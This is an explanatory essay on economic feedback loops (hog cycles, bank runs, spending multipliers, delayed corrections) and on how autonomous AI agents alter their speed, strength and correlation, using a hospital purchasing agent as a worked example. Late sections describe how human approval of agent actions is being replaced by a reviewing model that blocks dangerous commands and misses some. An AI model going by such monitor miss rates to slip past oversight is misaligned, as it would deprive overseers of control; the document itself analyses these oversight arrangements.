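# How autonomous AI enters feedback loops that once ran through people

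## What is a feedback loop, and what did people do in it?

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a system's output later becomes an input to the same system. Economies and societies contain many of them. The price of a good affects how much of it producers make, and how much they make affects the next price. One person's spending becomes another person's wages, which that person then spends. Research yields tools that make later research faster. Until recently, most of these loops advanced only when a person noticed something, decided what to do about it, and acted.

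AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by observing, choosing actions and using tools. They can now take some of those steps without a person asking for each one. As a result, some feedback loops may speed up or strengthen, and others may weaken or break. Predicting which will happen requires knowing something about what people did in the loops, including things they did unintentionally, such as being late.

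### Balancing loops, reinforcing loops, delay and gain

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same definition of a feedback loop and adds that most technologies arguably have feedback effects of some kind. An analysis therefore has to establish a loop's direction as well as its existence. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a loop can either amplify or dampen what a system does. A reinforcing loop enlarges an initial change, while a balancing loop counteracts it.

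The American hog market of a century ago is the classic balancing loop. Haas and Ezekiel's *Factors Affecting the Price of Hogs* (1926), a US Department of Agriculture bulletin, described some five million producers who used the price of hogs to decide whether to raise more or fewer. Corn was the main feed, so profit depended on both prices. Between 1896 and 1914, 100 pounds of heavy hogs in Chicago sold for the price of 11.4 bushels of corn on average. When hogs sold for more than that, farmers bred more sows, and the extra pigs eventually pushed the price down. When hogs sold for less, farmers bred fewer sows and the price recovered.

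Hog supply responded to prices only after a long delay. Farmers who saw good prices in summer and fall bred extra sows that fall. The sows gave birth in spring, and most of the pigs went to market the following fall and winter, a year to a year and a half after the price that had prompted the breeding. This is the loop's delay, the time between a change and the return of its effect. Haas and Ezekiel traced one case that began in the spring of 1906, when hog prices became favorable for the first time in several years and farmers bred more sows. By winter none of the extra pigs had reached market, so prices stayed good and farmers enlarged their breeding herds again. The accumulated increase arrived in late 1907 and 1908, and prices fell. Farmers then cut back too far, and supplies dropped markedly in 1909 and 1910. Peaks in supply generally came about three years apart, though the gap was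 sometimes two years and once five.

*The Cobweb Theorem* (Ezekiel, 1938) set out the general theory. Producers choose their output based on today's price, the output arrives one period later, and the price then settles where buyers will take all of it. On a supply and demand diagram, the path of price and output winds like a web around the point where the curves cross. The paper distinguished markets where the swings shrink from those where they stay the same size and those where they grow.

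These cases differ in loop gain, which is how much of a change comes back after one pass round the loop. Suppose a price 10 percent above normal leads, one season later, to a price 8 percent below it. The gain is 0.8, the next deviation is 6.4 percent, and the swings die away. If the price had come back 12 percent below normal, each swing would have been larger than the last. *Cobweb Theory, Market Stability, and Price Expectations* (Poitras, 2023) describes a historical example. In 1925 the American economist Henry Moore estimated supply and demand for potatoes and assumed that the market would return to balance after a disturbance. In 1930 the Italian economist Umberto Ricci showed that Moore's own figures implied growing swings. They give a gain of about 1.14, so each swing would be about 14 percent larger than the last. Ricci also showed that a slight change in the supply curve was enough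 to make the swings shrink.

The general idea fits hogs better than the precise theorem does. A full cobweb cycle takes two passes round the loop, so a delay of a year and a half per pass gives the three-year cycle that Haas and Ezekiel saw. But Harlow (1960), in *The Hog Cycle and the Cobweb Theorem*, reported a strikingly regular four-year cycle over the preceding decade, whereas users of the theorem usually predicted a two-year cycle. *The Hog Cycle as Harmonic Motion* proposes instead that the price determines how fast farmers expand or shrink production, rather than the level they aim for. A steady oscillation under that rule lasts four delays instead of two, so a one-year delay would produce a four-year cycle.

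A bank run is the standard example of a reinforcing loop. A bank lends out most of what its depositors bring in, so it cannot repay all of them at once. When some withdraw, others have reason to fear that the cash will run out before their turn, and their withdrawals give more people the same reason. If every ten withdrawals frighten twelve more depositors into withdrawing, the gain is 1.2 and the run grows until the bank closes or somebody lends it cash. If every ten frighten only five, the run dies out. Deposit insurance works mainly by lowering the gain, because a guaranteed depositor has little reason to hurry.

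A run can bring down a sound bank because the belief that the bank will fail helps make it fail. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, discuss a related pattern called "performative prediction". In their example, software forecasts house prices, people act on the forecasts, and their actions change the prices the software later has to forecast.

A reinforcing loop does not have to grow without limit, however. Suppose a government pays builders an extra $100, and everyone who receives extra income spends 80 cents of each dollar. The builders spend $80, the shopkeepers who receive it spend $64, and so on in shrinking rounds. Total extra spending levels off at 100 / (1 − 0.8), or $500, because the loop's gain, 0.8, is below one. Economists call this effect the spending multiplier. The British economist Richard Kahn worked it out in 1931, and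 John Maynard Keynes built much of his *General Theory* (1936) around it.

Cunningham and colleagues compute a loop's strength, or gain, by multiplying the elasticities of its links. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in an input. Suppose that in an imaginary hog market, a one percent rise in price leads farmers to raise output by 0.5 percent, and a one percent rise in output lowers the price by 1.6 percent. The gain is 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8. If farmers respond half as strongly, the gain drops to 0.4, even though buyers haven't changed. When a loop runs through people, their responsiveness is one of the elasticities being multiplied.

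### How economists came to think in loops

Observers noticed such cycles long before they had general terms for them. Poitras finds the earliest report of cobweb-like prices in a 1704 French treatise on grain by Pierre de Boisguilbert. In 1930, the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, the American Henry Schultz and Ricci worked out the theory, apparently independently.

The wider vocabulary of feedback came from engineering. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *Cybernetics* (1948) that machines and animals both control their actions by comparing a result with an aim and correcting the difference. A correction that is too strong or too late makes the system oscillate. A. W. Phillips, an economist who had trained as an engineer, applied this idea to governments in his 1954 paper "Stabilisation Policy in a Closed Economy". He modeled an authority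 that adjusts spending in response to the gap between actual and desired output, and showed that a strong but delayed response could cause the fluctuations it was meant to remove.

Gunnar Myrdal, a Swedish economist, was more interested in reinforcing loops. In *An American Dilemma* (1944), he argued that white prejudice kept Black Americans poor and that their poverty reinforced the prejudice. He called this process cumulative causation and later used it to explain why poor regions fall further behind rich ones. At MIT, Jay Forrester simulated supply chains in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) and found that a modest rise in retail sales could cause large swings in factory output, because managers at every stage reordered based on late information. Forrester wrote the managers' habits into his equations as decision rules, alongside shipping times and stocks. He thus treated people as links in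 the loop, each with a delay and a strength that an analyst could estimate.

### Noticing, deciding, starting and carrying out

A person in a feedback loop has to notice a change, decide what to do about it, start doing it and carry it out. Haas and Ezekiel wrote that the economic forces behind the hog price reached the market "only through the reactions of a large number of different men". Their bulletin gives enough detail to follow one of those men through these four steps.

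By 1926, farmers could notice changes in hog prices fairly easily. Market news came by newspaper, mail and radio, and prices at Iowa country markets followed those in Chicago with practically no lag. Farmers compared the price of hogs with the price of corn.

Deciding meant judging whether the price would last, and farmers differed a great deal in how they did this. Haas and Ezekiel published seven years of records from three farms in Indiana. One farmer bred for the price he expected, and in five of the seven years he had more hogs to sell when they were expensive relative to corn or fewer when they were cheap. Another kept a steady herd and stored corn from years of heavy crops. The third followed current and past prices, and in five of the seven years he had few hogs when they were expensive or many when they were cheap. According to the bulletin, most hog farmers behaved much like the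 third.

In the fall, the farmer bred the extra sows without anyone telling him to. This step, initiation, differs from deciding, since a farmer can conclude that more hogs would be profitable and still not breed them because he lacks the money or nerve. It also differs from choosing the goal, which for the farmer was an income, and from approving an action that somebody else proposes, as a banker does with a loan.

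In pig farming, carrying out a decision took most of the labor and nearly all of the time. Sows need months to farrow and pigs need months to fatten, so a farmer who noticed and decided instantly would have shortened a delay of more than a year by only days or weeks. In a bank run, a withdrawal takes minutes once the depositor reaches the counter, and most of the delay consists of people hearing the news, worrying about it and making their way to the bank. A loop like the bank run can therefore speed up far more when something other than a person notices the change and starts the response.

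### What people brought besides labor

People also shaped these loops through their limitations and their interests. The clearest example is limited attention, since nobody watches every price and news reaches some people later than others. In *Rational Expectations and the Theory of Price Movements*, Muth (1961) analyzed a market in which some firms learn of events one period late, and showed that the average forecast behaves as if everyone had given the latest event less than its full weight. News with a lasting effect on prices therefore enters the loop gradually, which softens the first reaction. But inattention also kept the hog cycle going, because the typical farmer ignored how similar prices had worked out in earlier years.

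Loops often paused when people stopped work for the day, which gave others time to intervene. When a bank closes for the night, it stops paying out, and its managers can use those hours to look for cash. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt extended the pause by closing every bank in the United States for about a week. When the banks reopened, depositors brought much of their money back. Working hours made little difference in hog farming, because raising the pigs took much longer than the paperwork.

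Hesitation makes a response smaller as well as later. Poitras describes equations from 1958, by the agricultural economists Marc Nerlove and William Addison, in which farmers move each season only part of the way from last year's output to the output that prices would justify. If they go half the way, the first response is half as large. Some of that caution reflects the cost of changing a farm quickly, and some may reflect doubt. Surveys of businesses suggest something similar. Muth noted that firms' reported expectations generally understate the changes that follow. A smaller response lowers the gain, but a later one lengthens the delay, which can make the overshoot worse in a balancing loop, as Phillips showed for governments. Human slowness therefore tended to help in a bank run, where it left more time for a rescue, but it could do harm where people were correcting an error.

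People's differing judgments made the loop vary, but they also steadied it when their mistakes were independent. Muth showed that differences between firms' forecasts have a negligible effect in aggregate as long as one firm's errors are not strongly correlated with the errors of the others, because guesses that are too high largely cancel guesses that are too low. This condition is hard to meet, and the hog farmers did not meet it. The Indiana records show that their judgments differed, but most of them erred in the same direction at the same time, and their errors added up to a cycle that moved the whole market. Having many decision-makers did not guarantee that their mistakes would be independent.

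A personal stake gave people a reason to stop or to learn. The hog farmer who bred too many sows lost his own money. According to Poitras, the economist Norman Buchanan used this point in 1939 to object to the cobweb in which swings grow without limit. Producers' losses in such a market must exceed their profits, so it cannot last. Ronald Coase and Ronald Fowler had already challenged the assumption that producers expect current prices and costs to continue. Their 1935 study of British pig farming found that this assumption was wrong and that breeders tended to react to changes in profitability at once.

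Muth made the strongest case that self-interest corrects a loop. If economic theory predicted prices much better than firms did, an insider could profit from the difference by holding inventory, running a firm or selling forecasts. In a market with purely random shocks, those profits would disappear only once the average expected price equaled the equilibrium price, and then there could be no cobweb cycle. Haas and Ezekiel had hoped for something similar in 1926, writing that production would become smoother as more farmers acted on what current prices meant for the future. Yet Harlow was still describing a regular hog cycle in 1960. Self-interest may correct a loop, but the hog market suggests that this can take decades. Self-interest can also drive a loop, as in a bank run, where depositors withdraw their money because they fear losing it.

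### Links that machines already handled

Some of these loops already ran without people at every step. Thermostats have long switched furnaces on and off without anyone watching the temperature, which is a complete balancing loop. Income taxes and unemployment benefits do something similar for whole economies. When earnings fall, tax bills fall with them, and benefit payments rise as people lose their jobs, all without a new vote in the legislature. Economists call such rules automatic stabilizers, and they reduce the multiplier. If households spend 80 cents of each extra dollar they take home, a tax of 25 cents on each extra dollar they earn lowers the gain from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.75, or 0.6, so $100 of government spending generates $250 in total instead of $500. Programmed trading automated more links in finance, and in the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading algorithms entered what Hammond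 and colleagues describe as an unexpected feedback loop.

In each of these cases people built the mechanism for one task and chose where it applied. An engineer decided that the thermostat would respond to temperature by working a switch and do nothing else. A legislature set the tax rates and the conditions for benefits, and a worker who lost a job usually still had to file a claim to get them. The trading firm picked the markets and wrote the rules for buying and selling. None of these mechanisms could take up a different problem when circumstances changed. To extend one to a new loop, a person had to notice the opportunity, decide it was worth the trouble and start the work.

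## What does it mean for an AI system to act without waiting for a person?

A general AI agent can take over part of that work. It can notice an opportunity outside its original task, judge it worth pursuing, and start on it. People usually call such a system autonomous, but they also use the word for a program that runs unattended for a long time. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people use its Claude models, defines autonomy roughly as how far an agent operates without human direction and oversight. Anthropic treats autonomy as a property of a deployment rather than of a model, because the user's supervision and the product's design affect it too.

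Four questions help show what an agent does to a feedback loop: who sets the goal, who starts an action, who approves it and who carries it out. The answers can vary independently. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the programmer sets the goal and starts the work, and the agent carries it out, but the programmer may have to approve each command. A bank's fraud software can start the process of blocking a card, then wait for a clerk to approve it. An agent that works for ten seconds whenever a price changes keeps the loop moving. One that works alone for five hours after a request may look more autonomous, but the loop then waits for the next request.

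### A ladder of initiation

The table below ranks common arrangements by how much of the starting people have handed over.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | What starts each action | Where approval comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool used on request | The user, each time | The user's request | The request itself |
| Fixed rule | The designer, once | A measurement crossing a threshold | Before installation |
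| Agent woken by a schedule or event | The user, once for each kind of task | A clock or an incoming message | Wherever the user requires it |
| Agent with a standing goal | The user, once, in general terms | The agent's judgment that something needs doing | At limits the user sets in advance |
| Agent that also holds a budget and starts other agents | The user for the first agent, which then sets goals for the others | Any of the agents | Mainly when someone grants or renews the budget |

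An agent that summarizes the mail at seven each morning runs on a schedule and has little discretion. An agent with a standing goal, meaning an instruction it keeps acting on as circumstances change, also has to decide whether anything needs doing and, if so, what.

Anthropic found examples of both in a sample of nearly one million tool calls, which are single uses of a tool such as running code or sending a message. Claude rated groups of similar calls for autonomy on a scale of 1 to 10. Routine checks of a computer system's health scored 8.0, cryptocurrency trading for profit 7.7, and watching email for urgent business messages 7.5. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons, and it could not tell whether the trades were real.

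The most autonomous systems are still mostly proposals. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, quote an instruction imagined by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, which tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The agent would have to choose what to buy, from whom and when. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, describe a hypothetical exchange between three agents, all owned by people, that no person starts. One robot pays a nearby robot to do a job for it. Before accepting the job, the second robot buys advice from the third agent on whether the price is fair.

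### One cycle of a purchasing agent

Suppose a hospital uses 40 boxes of gloves a day and its supplier takes ten days to deliver. The purchasing manager gives an agent a standing goal to keep the hospital supplied with gloves, hold 100 boxes in reserve, and spend as little as possible. The agent must ask before placing any order above $5,000. It can read the stock records and the purchasing inbox and place orders.

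The cycle begins with a trigger. The agent runs every hour and whenever a message arrives. One night at 2 a.m., the supplier writes that its factory will close for two weeks, starting in ten days. The manager can influence this stage by choosing the triggers or switching the agent off.

In the next step, observation, the agent reads the email, finds 900 boxes in stock and confirms the rate of use. A person can restrict which records the agent sees, but can correct a wrong record only if somebody spots the mistake.

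The agent then makes a plan. An order placed after the factory closes would not arrive until day 34, ten days after it reopens. To last until then, the hospital needs 40 × 34, or 1,360 boxes, plus the reserve of 100, so it is 560 boxes short and has to order them before the closure. The manager could require the agent to show her this plan first, in which case the loop would pause until she read it.

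The agent then acts. At $8 a box, the order costs $4,480, which is below the limit, so the agent sends it. A larger order would have waited for the manager. She can still cancel the order after it goes out, though perhaps only until the supplier ships it.

Afterward, the agent checks the supplier's confirmation against the order, and later checks the delivery against both. A person can audit the same records, but a manager who reads a daily summary can stop only tomorrow's orders, not the ones that went out overnight.

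The next trigger may be the hourly timer, a late delivery or a new price. Some of these events result from the agent's own earlier orders, which changed the hospital's stock and, if large enough, the supplier's prices. When such an event triggers the agent again, the loop has completed without anyone at the hospital taking part. Tomašev and colleagues expect real-time oversight to be impossible in many such systems because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and they conclude that guardrails must be in place beforehand.

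### What a general agent adds to a fixed rule

Hospitals could automate reordering long before they had AI agents. A rule can place an order when stock falls to the amount needed during delivery plus the reserve. In the example, that is 40 boxes a day × 10 days + 100, or 500 boxes. Stock would reach 500 on the day the factory closed. The hospital would run out on day 23, and the new boxes would arrive on day 34. The rule fails because it responds only to the stock count, and the warning came in an email.

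An agent can switch between tasks. After reading the email about the closure, it might look up the contract, write to a second supplier and warn the wards. Tomašev and colleagues contrast this flexibility with earlier inventions, which mostly raised productivity in one or a few narrow areas at a time.

Flexibility also allows an agent to connect loops that nobody meant to connect. Suppose the purchasing agent finds that news reports of glove shortages often come before late deliveries, so it starts ordering extra whenever they appear. If agents at many hospitals do the same, their orders empty the warehouses, which leads to more reports of shortages. The balancing loop that kept each hospital's shelves full is now part of a reinforcing loop that runs through the news. Human buyers cause the same trouble when they hoard. Unlike a reorder rule based only on the stock count, an agent can also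 create this link while doing just what its owner asked.

Hadfield and Koh consider what happens when such agents spread through an economy. Agents that shop for people would make it easier to search and compare prices, but they would also follow their owners' wishes imperfectly. As a result, people would get somewhat the wrong goods, and prices would stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh show that prices are not distorted this way if each buyer is small relative to the market and the agents' mistakes are independent and average out to zero. Muth placed a similar condition on firms' forecasts, and the hog farmers failed to meet it. Firms that run copies of one agent might also fail to meet it, because the copies could all make the same mistake at once.

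Hadfield and Koh describe an "automation feedback loop" in which a firm's agents produce data as they work, the firm uses the data to improve them, and it copies the improvement to every agent it runs. Skilled employees also learn on the job, but a firm cannot copy them. If the firm's costs kept falling as it grew, production would tend to concentrate in a few large firms. Hadfield and Koh offer this as a possibility for economists to study and present no measurements of it.

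### The objection that a person always starts it

One view is that a person initiated everything the purchasing agent did, because someone deployed it, pays for it and can turn it off. On this view, it is misleading to say that machines start things.

The objection is strong when the question is who is responsible. Hadfield and Koh discuss a rule that would register every agent to an identified person or organization, who would answer for all its actions. They also see difficulties with it. Few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor prevent, and a principal usually answers only for what an agent had actual or apparent authority to do. That authority is hard to define when the instruction is as broad as "go make $1 million". A developer also can't be sure that an agent is pursuing exactly the goal somebody gave it.

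For timing, though, where the goal came from matters much less than what starts each action. The hog farmer chose his goal once, but the hog cycle followed the breeding decisions he made every fall. Similarly, if the hospital manager reviews glove stocks every Monday, she sees a change three and a half days after it happens, on average. An agent that checks every hour cuts the average delay to half an hour, and all 8,760 of its checks in a year follow from one instruction.

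As with hogs and bank runs, how much the agent shortens the delay depends on how slow the rest of the loop is. With a ten-day delivery, the total delay falls by about a quarter, from about thirteen and a half days to about ten. If the hospital were buying computing time that arrived within a minute, almost the whole delay would disappear. The person who deploys the agent has some control over its tempo, because she can choose hourly checks over weekly ones, but she chooses before she knows what the agent will find.

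### How long a task an agent can finish

A feedback loop can run without people only if the AI agent usually does its part correctly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of how much a model can do unaided on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half.

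METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks. METR says the measure does not show how long an agent can act autonomously, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Horizons have grown very quickly, from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to the journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR's confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could show its upper limit. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to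 89. By May, METR was warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and it published new results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse where the work called for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful.

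Equal proportional increases in task length do not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), reanalyzes 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

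For an agent with a standing goal, how often it gets a task right may matter more than the longest task it can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so by the same logic a year of glove orders is one short task repeated. At 24 checks a day, an agent that is right 99 percent of the time makes a mistake about every four days, while one that is right 80 percent of the time makes nearly five a day. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 percent standard does not address reliable performance at all. METR replies to this kind of criticism that a 99 percent horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar.

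Failures also cluster in particular tasks. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, and failed every time on another third. A purchasing agent with the same pattern could handle ordinary days well but get one kind of problem wrong whenever it came up.

Agents do much worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own research. Agents reached 80 percent success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark-based estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap comes from the human timings, since METR uses people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be up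 to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times longer. However, Naam extrapolated those estimates from a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are less certain than the direction of the gap.

### How far deployed agents work alone

Anthropic's study measured what people allow agents to do, which is often less than the agents could manage. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when Claude began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic concluded that better models were not the only cause and that users' growing trust probably contributed. A person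 opened each of these interactive sessions, so the timings show how long an agent keeps going after someone starts it but provide little evidence about agents that start themselves.

Newer users let Claude run without approving individual steps in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. In a feedback loop, this means the system no longer waits for approval on each pass, but a person who is watching can still stop it.

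Across the wider sample of tool calls, which came from Anthropic's business customers as well as individual developers, 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic regards its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude classified the calls and sometimes labeled them as involving a person when none was involved. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where results are unusually easy to test, so the pattern may not carry over to purchasing or medicine.

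Later figures suggest that people still do much of the directing. Anthropic examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made 70 percent of the planning decisions and Claude did about 80 percent of the execution, according to DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), which is a weak source because it is a machine-written summary. Mediafax's *Claude, asistentul AI creat de Anthropic, își va dezvolta următorul model* reports that even the research Claude "leads" at Anthropic begins with a high-level instruction and stays under human supervision.

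The shift from human to machine approval is speeding up. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, by default, most paying users would no longer have to approve each step. Instead, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classes as dangerous. If the agent finds no safer route, it can ask the user. According to Business Today's *Anthropic is making Claude Code more autonomous*, the company made the change because users had approved 97 percent of requests and people caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, compared with 89 percent for the reviewing model. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the model still misses about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic continues to recommend that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

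## How do speed, strength and similarity of response change a loop?

Replacing a person with a machine at one step of a loop can change how soon the response comes, how large it is, and how closely it matches other responses. One replacement often changes all three, so it is easy to blame speed for trouble that comes from strength or similarity, even though some loops become steadier when they speed up.

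### Strength and speed in a reinforcing loop

In any reinforcing loop whose gain g is below one, the total effect is the original shock multiplied by 1/(1 − g), the same formula as the spending multiplier. If bad news leads 100 bank depositors to withdraw their money and every ten withdrawals prompt five more, g is 0.5 and the total is 200 withdrawals. If every ten prompt eight more, g is 0.8 and the total is 500. A small increase in g matters much more when g is close to one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 50 withdrawals, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 500.

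Speed does not appear in this formula. At a gain of 0.8, more than 450 of the 500 withdrawals have happened by ten passes after the first hundred. Ten passes take ten days if depositors need a day to hear the news and act, and ten hours if they need an hour. The bank pays out the same total in both cases, but it has less time to find the cash when depositors act faster. Agents that watched the news for depositors would probably raise the gain as well as the speed, because fewer depositors would miss the news or put off acting on it.

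Speed matters more when the gain is above one, because a deviation then grows with each pass, and a shorter delay between passes leaves people less time to notice. Suppose buyers bid more for houses when prices have risen, so a price $1,000 above its usual level leads to one $1,050 above it on the next pass. The gain is 1.05, and the deviation doubles in about 14.2 passes. If buyers rely on monthly price reports, each pass takes 30 days and doubling takes 426 days. If their agents read new listings and adjust their bids every day, doubling takes 14 days.

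*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) similarly separates speed from gain in a mathematical model of AI research. In the model's simplest version, adding researchers or computing power speeds up progress without changing whether improvements amplify one another. Once they do, the speed of amplification is limited by how long an improvement takes to return as better research tools. Burtsev also shows that a loop with a gain just above one amplifies so slowly at first that it is hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. The speed of change is therefore poor evidence of whether the gain is above one.

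### Speed in a balancing loop

In a balancing loop, a shorter delay usually helps, because each correction relies on more recent information. The simplest model is

dx/dt = −k × x(t − d)

Here x is the gap between where something is and where it should be, d is the delay, and k is the strength of the correction. For example, suppose a warehouse is 100 boxes short. Its buyer uses stock records that are two days old and orders half the recorded shortage each day, so d is 2 days and k is 0.5 per day. When the records show a surplus, the buyer sends back half the recorded surplus each day.

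Whether the stock settles depends on k multiplied by d. At k = 0.5 a day, the buyer orders fast enough to close the gap in two days, so kd is the delay divided by the time in which the buyer tries to close the gap. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, sets out the possible outcomes. If kd is at most about 0.37 (1/e), the gap closes without overshooting. If kd is between that and about 1.57 (π/2), the stock swings between shortage and surplus, but the swings die out. Above π/2, each swing is larger than the last.

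The table applies this rule to the warehouse, starting each time with a steady shortage of 100 boxes.

| Strength k | Delay d | kd | What happens to the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 a day | 2 days | 1 | It becomes a surplus of 50 boxes, then a shortage of about 24, and the swings die out |
| 0.5 a day | Half a day | 0.25 | It shrinks steadily, roughly halving each day |
| 4 a day | Half a day | 2 | It becomes a surplus of 150 boxes within 18 hours, then a shortage of about 208, and the swings keep growing |

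Replacing the buyer with an agent that has fresher records removes the swings, provided the agent responds no more strongly than the buyer did. In the last row, the delay is a quarter as long but the response is eight times as strong, so kd doubles. With a half-day delay, k could have risen to about 3.1 a day before the swings started to grow. An owner who sees an agent get quick results may be tempted to let it correct harder, which can cancel the benefit of the shorter delay.

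The strength of an agent's response can matter even when its speed stays the same. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise based on the kind of supply chain Forrester simulated. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide once a week how much to order, and shipments typically take two weeks. Players tend to produce the same swings Forrester found, partly because they forget about beer already on its way. The agents faced the same weekly turns and shipping delays as people, so any advantage had to come from better orders.

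Qwen-3 4B, a small model that works through problems step by step, cut costs by 77 percent compared with teams of students, and by up to 80 percent with extra information and limits on its orders. Without such help, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33 percent, while earlier models roughly doubled them. When Long and colleagues capped each agent's orders with a fixed budget, costs fell by another 25 percent for GPT-5 mini and by 41 percent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, because the cap limited how strongly an agent could respond to an empty shelf.

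Results varied widely between runs. Over 30 runs under identical conditions, GPT-5 mini's costs averaged 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed most, and the differences grew from week to week. Customer demand was the same every time, so the variation came from small inconsistencies in the agents' own behavior, which the supply chain amplified.

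Machines can also need more passes than people to settle a balancing loop. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans* (2025) compared people with two older OpenAI models in experimental markets. In markets where a high price tended to lower the next one, people typically reached the equilibrium within ten steps, GPT-4 took 10 to 15, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. If people needed a day for each step and GPT-3.5 needed a minute, GPT-3.5's market would still settle far sooner. But if each step had to wait for a harvest or a delivery, its market would settle later than the human one because it needs more steps.

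### Similar responses

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a purchasing agent whose weekly order is typically about 10 boxes too high or too low. If the errors are independent, most of them cancel, and the combined orders are typically off by only about 316 boxes. If the agents tend to make the same mistakes, far less of the error cancels, and the combined orders are typically off by more.

Statisticians measure this tendency with a correlation r, which is 0 when errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each of N agents has an error with variance s² (the square of its typical size) and every pair has correlation r, the variance of their average is

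s² × (1 + (N − 1)r) / N

For 1,000 agents, the variance of the average is 0.001 s² when r is 0 and about 0.30 s² when r is 0.3. The typical error in the hospitals' combined orders therefore rises from 316 boxes to nearly 5,500. Adding more hospitals would hardly reduce the variance of the average, because it never falls below r × s². At a correlation of 0.3, even a very large number of agents averages out errors only slightly better than three independent agents would.

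The correlation between agents' errors, r, determines how large a shock those errors create together, and gain determines how much the loop adds to that shock. Muth's condition on forecasts and Hadfield and Koh's condition on agents' mistakes both require r to be close to zero.

AI agents may fail this requirement for reasons specific to them. Foundation models are large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses. Hammond and colleagues expect a few of them to power a great many agents because the best ones are so expensive to build. Even models from different companies learn from overlapping data. As a result, agents could interpret a signal the same way and all sell at once, even if their owners think the agents are unrelated.

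Asking one model the same question many times does not solve the problem. In the Beer Game, Long and colleagues had each agent generate 10 or 100 answers and place the most common order. Costly extremes remained, and orders still varied substantially between runs. Voting removes only the mistakes that the answers do not share. Long and colleagues blame weaknesses in the models' underlying approach, such as overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer in transit, and these weaknesses recur when a model generates more answers.

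Similar agents do not necessarily make a market unstable. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that language models' trading results varied less than people's, which suggests that their strategies were more alike. Yet prices stayed closer to the asset's underlying value than they typically do with human traders.

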